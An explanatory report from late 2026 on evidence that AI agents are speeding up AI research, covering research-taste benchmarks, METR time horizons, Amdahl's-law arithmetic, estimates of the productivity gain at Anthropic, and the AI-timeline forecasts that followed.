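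In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from Redwood Research, since METR had used it to test Opus 5.5 two months earlier. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts often disagree about whether a position is right, but they can judge whether an argument against it is good.

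A model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. The score is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The experts gave 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the arguments were rated by only one person. Because experts disagree, even an excellent judge would score well below 1, and the fair comparison is with other experts' scores.

METR had seen a similar split in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could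 fully automate AI R&D.

### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

The best evidence that models are acquiring research taste comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. A task might be to find the best way to fine-tune a model for a particular job. A model does better by learning more from each experiment, and so reaching a given result with less computing power. Its own programming skill can't give it an advantage, because every model uses the same coding agent.

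Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, needing about 43% of the computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn had recruited 24 experts, and the best attempt on each task is a much tougher standard than the average. They found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, models matched the best human attempts around early summer 2026.

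This result deserves a lot of weight because choosing experiments is one of the skills that sceptics expected AI to lack, and it matters a great deal to companies whose researchers compete for computing power. The result also conflicts with the findings from MLS-Bench, where most agents did worse when they could divide their budget among small experiments. The models in that test were several months older, and models have apparently become several times more efficient since then.

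A test with a similar name gave a very different result. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, clearly below the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for a human. Guessing gives 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs a model that guessed would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best model may have been little better than chance.

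The tasks differ in the feedback the model gets. In TasteVal, the model is given a goal and can use each experiment's result to correct a bad guess. In TASTE, the model must judge a proposal before anyone has run an experiment, much as a research director does when choosing a team's work for the next six months. The benefit of a safety project may also take years to appear, if anyone can measure it at all.

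TasteVal measures success by what the experiments achieve, so a model can prove the experts wrong. TASTE instead counts the experts' opinion as the correct answer, so a model with better judgement would lose points when it disagreed with them. Low scores on TASTE are therefore somewhat ambiguous, although it seems unlikely that such a model would agree with the experts only slightly more often than chance.

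Bradley's prediction that models would lack "research taste" therefore already looks wrong for choosing experiments towards a fixed goal. TASTE and the shadow evaluations still support it for choosing the goal or knowing when a line of research has failed.

### Whether judgement is improving too

A low score today may be a poor guide to next year's score. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years, and he calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. He reports similar progress on another Redwood Research test, in which models comment on notes about AI alignment research.

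He explains this by arguing that tasks vary in how easily they can be verified. A company can still train a model on work that takes longer or costs more to check, and skills learned on easily checked tasks partly carry over. He accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average, but still considers the pace fast.

Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work give some support to this view. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) had assembled a wider set of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI by the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. The tasks and grading had changed since February, so the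 two results don't measure a rate of progress, but they suggest that models can now do much of the work on tasks that no program can grade.

Stronger set-ups also did better within the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning and judged the resulting papers too poor to send to the original authors. More reasoning improved the literature reviews and writing a good deal, but the agents still settled too early on weak ideas. Stronger models than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since come out, but nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of them.

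TASTE is hard to reconcile with Todd's argument. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that when the test was rerun with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, the test is too small to detect an improvement of a few points, but a model that matched people's 77% would almost never score near 50%. If TasteVal's trend held, efficiency at choosing experiments would have doubled in the three months between the original test and the rerun.

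## From automated tasks to faster research

Even agents with poor research judgement could speed up research if people made the judgements and left the rest to the agents. The time saved depends heavily on how much of the work the agents can take over.

### How much of AI research the benchmarks cover

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. The standard American list, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks are too broad to be much use here. For example, one task for computer scientists is to analyse problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks at a leading AI company, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for instance, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping a model's service to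 users stable.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1, it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

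The three benchmarks touch only a few of the tasks that Epoch AI mentions:

| Task | SWE-bench | CORE-Bench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Repairs to existing code | Getting existing code to run | Yes |
| Deciding which experiment to run next | No | No | Yes, towards a fixed goal |
| Watching training runs and fixing problems | No | Short runs only | Small runs only |
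| Keeping large clusters of chips working | No | No | No |
| Keeping the service to users stable | No | No | No |
| Deciding whether to scale up a training method | No | No | No |
| Summing up the findings in a memo | No | No | No |

A model could get full marks on all three benchmarks without being tested on the last four rows. The ratings also don't show what share of the work AI can automate. They are Epoch AI's subjective judgements, the tasks take very different amounts of time, and a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that AI does 60% of a task. Epoch AI adds that AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on how people work now would not cover.

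Benchmark coverage is also a poor guide to which tasks agents can do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports internal OpenAI figures showing that agents there finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which the three benchmarks hardly test. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), even though benchmarks test coding most.

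### How quickly the share is growing

AI can take over more of the work as it learns to complete longer tasks, and METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of that. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

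probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's probability of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt.

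Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times for earlier periods, and Kinniment and colleagues provide the latest one:

| Period | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

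The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. METR has since added longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

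Increasing a model's time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of today's best models are already far beyond 30 minutes, so this difference can't explain why they now double faster.

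The larger doubt is whether horizons measured on METR's tasks apply to a company's own work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project. Someone who already knows the project might do the same task much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' benchmark results and compared them with companies' figures for their own work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

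Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam considers the objections that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Requiring 80% reliability also makes the companies' figures look very low. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks must have a 50% horizon of about two hours, even if its 80% horizon is only minutes. But a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore, and it is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

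### Why the remaining work matters so much

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI makes 60 of them go ten times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, but the other 40 stay as they were. The project now takes 46 hours, so a tenfold speed-up on most of the work has made the whole only about 2.2 times as fast. If f is the share of the work that AI automates and s is how much faster that share becomes, then

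speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f):

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI handles 60% of the work, making that share another ten times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up. Raising the share to 90% more than doubles the speed-up. Better performance on tasks that agents can already do may therefore matter much less than the first signs of success on tasks they can't yet do.

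The formula assumes that people do the same tasks in the same proportions as before, one after another, and that AI creates no extra work. But checking the agent's output is extra work. If it takes the researcher in the example 10 hours, the project takes 56 hours and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

Limited computing power can also slow the project. Suppose a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast. AI could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, as the models in TasteVal did, but that is a different skill from writing code faster.

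Reallocated effort pushes the answer up. Once code becomes cheap, researchers can run analyses that were not worth the trouble before. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which here would be

research output = (automated work)^f × (other work)^(1 − f)

Under this model, researchers who divide their time optimally become s^f times as productive. With s = 10, that gives 4.0 when f is 0.6 and 7.9 when f is 0.9, compared with 2.2 and 5.3 from the first formula, and the gain has no upper limit as s grows. The two formulas differ in whether extra code can make up for a shortage of something else, such as good ideas. No general rule settles that for AI research, but a company can use its own figures to narrow it down.

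### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who introduced time horizons, tried to estimate the true gain.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. The Cobb-Douglas model then gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. The result stays close to 2.8 when he treats code as a better or worse substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, an eightfold rise in code is possible only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers must be spending nearly all their time on code, so the speed-up per hour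 is smaller. He can rule out only the strict bottleneck formula, because with half the work automated, research output and the code that goes into it could at most double, which is inconsistent with an eightfold rise in code.

This reasoning holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and Kwa's critics dispute that. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by the middle of that range lowers the estimated gain to about 2.1. One colleague thinks much of the new code also has little value, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much useful code, which would mean a gain of 1.6 by Kwa's method. Kwa accepts that any of these problems could matter, but still considers a gain of more than 2 likely and puts his central estimate at about 2.5.

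He also assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good. The same trial is a reason for caution, because the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. People who enjoy coding with AI may do more of it than their research needs. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

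The result also depends heavily on the assumption that coding was half the job, which Kwa chose because people he asked found it reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company writes three times as much code with AI but releases only a third more products. Kwa's model would fit those figures if coding had a weight of about a quarter instead of a half. Anthropic's eightfold rise would then mean a gain of about 1.7 times.

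A developer who responded to Kwa's analysis described a similar pattern on their team, which could test product ideas more easily than before but found good ones about as often. Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

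One way to avoid these assumptions is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR, which took no payment, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

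In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. How much the index has accelerated depends on the analysis:

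| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

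The shape of the rise is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone would not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models could be read as showing one step up and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

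*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

This evidence is partly circular, because the question is whether high benchmark scores lead to faster research, and METR measured the pace of research largely by benchmark scores. If Anthropic had become better at training models on tasks that a program can grade, AECI would rise faster even if the models were improving no faster at anything else. METR is right to limit its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and its tests in the same month still found models weaker at judgement than at coding.

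The argument is not entirely circular, because METR also had evidence that does not come from benchmarks. Besides the interviews and the data on staff and AI use, it saw measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that would keep the argument from being circular.

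That judgement deserves some weight. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its staff were not just confirming what they already believed. Anthropic's private estimates were also close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

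Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

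If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives the reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the gain comes from AI.

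Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods under the Cobb-Douglas model, which gives a range of 4 to 9. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra suggests that the necessary speed-up is now about 10. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

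The agreement between the figures of 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about the use of its models and found that its small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. The figure of 12 comes from informal reports, which may be no more accurate.

Kwa's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's. Under Cotra's assumptions, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' work would make methods improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's estimate covers only coding and dates from the spring, while METR's covers everything AI does and runs to October. Both can be right only if AI's contribution grew very quickly between spring and October or extended well beyond coding. Otherwise, METR has attributed too much of the gain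 to AI.

### Forecasts after the assessment

The strongest public reaction came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expects the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

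They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
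| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's own staff, so a mistake in either would shift several dates at once. The dates also depend on the assumptions used. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, it predicted a later date. They could not say with confidence why the model had been so wrong before, so it is hard to know how far to trust the revised version.

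Their milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is also weaker than full automation. It is reached, roughly, when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is close to what Cotra calls parity, so human researchers could still be contributing a good deal at that point.

Mowshowitz agrees that progress is faster than most people assumed, but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Clark has also moved his forecast forward, to 2027. Naam thinks the companies' data on their own work contradict forecasts like these. He wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

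*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines the economics of the feedback loop most closely. Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a rise in capability worth about two years of earlier progress seems to have produced a very large increase in research labour.

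He has changed his mind much less about the second link. If extra labour hardly helped without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic's progress could not have doubled mainly because of AI. He considers it more plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is not evidence for or against that. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

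One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that some methods work only in larger models. Davidson considers it possible that this is true of many of the best methods. If so, researchers with ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for the computing power to test them.
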